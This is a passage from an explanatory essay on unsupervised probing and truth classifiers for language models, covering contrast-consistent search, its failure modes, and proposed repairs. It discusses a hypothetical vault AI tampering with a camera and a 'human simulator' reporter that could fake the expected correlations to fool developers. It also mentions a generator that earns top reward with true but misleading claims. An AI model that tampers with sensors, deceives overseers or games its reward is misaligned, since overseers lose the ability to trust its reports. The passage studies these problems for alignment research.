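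The main objection came from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies the consistency rules perfectly. Let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is

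(1 − h − (1 − h))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The feature could be whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe would then output "yes" for those questions and "no" for the rest, with zero loss.

The theorem shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one test they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and in many runs contrast-consistent search perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

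In another test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the review. This looks a lot like the human simulator, but the prompt had made her opinion unusually prominent by introducing her as an expert whom everyone copied. Farquhar and colleagues then tried a subtler version in which the prompt described only Alice's general attitude and the task was to identify the topic of a text. Almost half of the probes learned her view on texts about companies and did fairly well on other texts.

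Their explanation is that these methods find whatever feature stands out most in the activations. Burns and colleagues' own results support this. They tried principal component analysis, which uses no consistency rule and finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about a point lower than that of their consistency-based method.

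### Attempts to repair the method

One way to deal with a distracting feature is to remove it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs of activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. With the random words, one cluster might contain the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts, and subtracting each cluster's average would remove most of the difference between them. This should help when the distraction divides the data into clear groups, but beliefs that people share about many different topics may not divide it that way.

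Canavan and colleagues ran preliminary tests of this repair, which didn't change their overall conclusions. They also tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. They started with school mathematics problems and changed one of the two proposed solutions. Saying that a character agreed with the solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The most harmful distraction, somebody's opinion, is also the one that matters most for the vault.

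They then used statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website. Each was labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's verdicts matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were some methods that combined many probes. Training on both easy labelled examples and consistency didn't reliably fix the problem either.

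The balance of answers in the training set also matters. Burns and colleagues used equal numbers of each answer, but a real collection of a model's statements may be mostly true, and nobody can balance it without knowing which statements are true. When all the mathematical solutions in the training set were correct, contrast-consistent search did significantly worse than with a balanced set. Oddly, it did as well or better when all of them were wrong. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use the method when they have no correct answers to check it against.

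Stricter consistency rules might work better. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault's AI system takes an action that looks harmless but helps it tamper with the camera. The predictor represents this connection, but people don't know about it. After this action, the camera will show the diamond about half the time, nearly always because of tampering.

| After the action | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
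|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

A person who sees the diamond thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, so the human simulator splits the cases between them. In its answers, the two events almost never happen together, although independent events with the same probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. In the direct translator's answers, the events coincide as often as independence predicts. Developers could penalise strange correlations without knowing what happened in any single case. Christiano and colleagues think that a bad reporter could still learn to fake the expected correlations, but that this would take much more work than satisfying Burns's two rules.

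### A model trained on church texts

A direct translator would still reproduce the model's mistakes. For example, a language model trained in 1543, mostly on church texts, might answer that Copernicus is wrong and the Earth does not go round the Sun. If the model also represents heliocentrism as false, that answer is honest. A perfect probe of its representations would classify heliocentrism as false, and so would most scholars whom the developers might have hired as labellers.

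This model lacks what some AI safety researchers call truth-seeking, the ability to use reasoning to check what it learned in training. Better labels can't easily teach this, because the labellers have learned the same mistakes on the questions where truth-seeking matters most.

We can test without labels whether a model is biased towards what it already believes. If a reasoner weighs evidence properly, nobody can predict from its starting opinion which way that opinion will move on average. Suppose the model begins with 80% confidence that the Sun goes round the Earth. Its confidence after reasoning, averaged over everything it might think of, should still be 80%. If the average is 90%, the model is favouring arguments for its existing belief. The test detects this bias but doesn't show whether the belief is true, and a model that never changed its mind would pass.

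Events can also provide labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A developer can ask for the probability q that something will happen, wait, and apply the Brier score, (q − o)², where o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a real chance of 70%, the expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 would score 0.25 on average, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

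Forecasts might have helped the church model, but not quickly. Copernicus's system wasn't clearly better than the old one at predicting where the planets would appear, and much of the decisive evidence came decades later, with Kepler's calculations and the telescope. In philosophy, there may never be an outcome to check a claim against. Learning from outcomes is probably the best remedy for mistaken labels where outcomes exist, but there are many questions it can't help with.

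### Statements with no agreed truth value

People can disagree about how to label a vague statement even when they have all the facts. Two careful people can agree on a man's exact height and disagree about whether he is tall, without either making a mistake. A developer could train the classifier to predict the share of people who would accept the statement. But a score of 0.5 for "He is tall" would then mean that half of people would accept it, while 0.5 for "This coin will land heads" would mean that it has an even chance of being true. Only the second score can be calibrated in the usual sense.

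Contested statements often mix facts and values. "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" is a factual claim on which the evidence is disputed, while "The minimum wage should be higher" also depends on what people care about. Ideally, a classifier would give the second kind a middling score. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of mathematical solutions and political value claims. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% would mean that the political scores varied as widely as the mathematical ones.

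None of the methods without labels for this task reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. They gave value claims nearly as much confidence as sums. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that combining school mathematics with politics is artificial. Still, a developer who used such scores as a reward would push the generator towards one side of disputes that have no factual answer. The politically biased reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts carry the same risk.

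Labelling statements takes judgement even when professional fact-checkers do it. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and anyone who turns these into two labels has to decide what to do with "Half True". Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, how to read an ambiguous one and how much context to require. Suppose a mayor says that unemployment halved during her term, and it did, but it also halved in every neighbouring city. A fact-checker who looks only at the number will rate the claim true, while one who thinks the mayor is claiming credit may rate it half true. A classifier trained on either person's ratings will learn that person's way of judging claims along with the facts.

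The mayor's claim is also true but misleading, and failing to catch such statements is a serious weakness in any system that scores claims one at a time. "This medicine doubles your risk of a stroke" may be accurate if the risk rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, yet many readers would conclude that the medicine is dangerous. A generator rewarded only for the share of its claims that are true could leave out the base rate and still receive the highest reward. To catch this, developers would have to measure what readers believe after reading the answer, which costs more and gives results that depend on who the readers are.

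### Penalising only clear falsehoods

Christiano and colleagues describe a rule that asks less of the labellers. For each answer A, the system generates an alternative A′. A gets a loss of 1 if a person is confident that it is clearly worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, "Breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck" gets a loss of 1 when the alternative is that nothing else happens. "France is hexagonal" gets 0, since nobody would call it clearly worse than "France is roughly hexagonal". The rule also weakens the human simulator's advantage over a direct translator. Training that rewards an exact match with human answers penalises the direct translator for every quirk in those answers, while this rule penalises a true answer only if people are confident that it is false.

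The case for such a standard rests on the different costs of the two mistakes. If labellers fail to penalise a doubtful claim, the generator goes on making it about as often as before. If they penalise a true claim, training teaches the generator to avoid the truth. For vague and contested statements the second mistake is common and the benefit of a verdict is small, so it is usually better to give none. (Scientist AI would avoid many of these verdicts differently, by recording who said what.)

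A narrow standard leaves misleading truths and answers like "No comment" unpenalised, so developers need a separate reward for useful answers. It mostly doesn't penalise single forecasts either, because giving a 10% chance to something that then happens isn't clearly wrong. It also doesn't protect against labellers who are confident but mistaken. Many scholars in 1543 would have called heliocentrism a clear falsehood. Such mistakes should be rare for ordinary facts, because labellers today can look up most popular misconceptions, but developers should be warier of confident labels in fields where experts have recently changed their minds.

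### The limit from computability

Even perfect labellers couldn't produce a classifier that is right about everything, because no computer program can correctly label every statement about whole numbers as true or false. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program that runs D on its own code, and runs forever if D outputs "stops" but stops if D outputs "runs forever". D is wrong about this program either way, so D can't exist. Mathematicians can translate "this program stops" into a statement about whole numbers, so a perfect classifier for such statements can't exist either, because we could use it to build D.

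This matters very little for everyday claims. The proof rules out a program that gives a correct verdict on every one of infinitely many statements. It doesn't stop a classifier from being right about 7 + 6, the capital of France or the side effects of a medicine, and a classifier that may answer "I don't know" needn't make any mistakes. For most questions people ask, a lack of evidence limits the classifier much more than computability does. Checking someone's birthday, for example, takes almost no computation but requires a record of the date.
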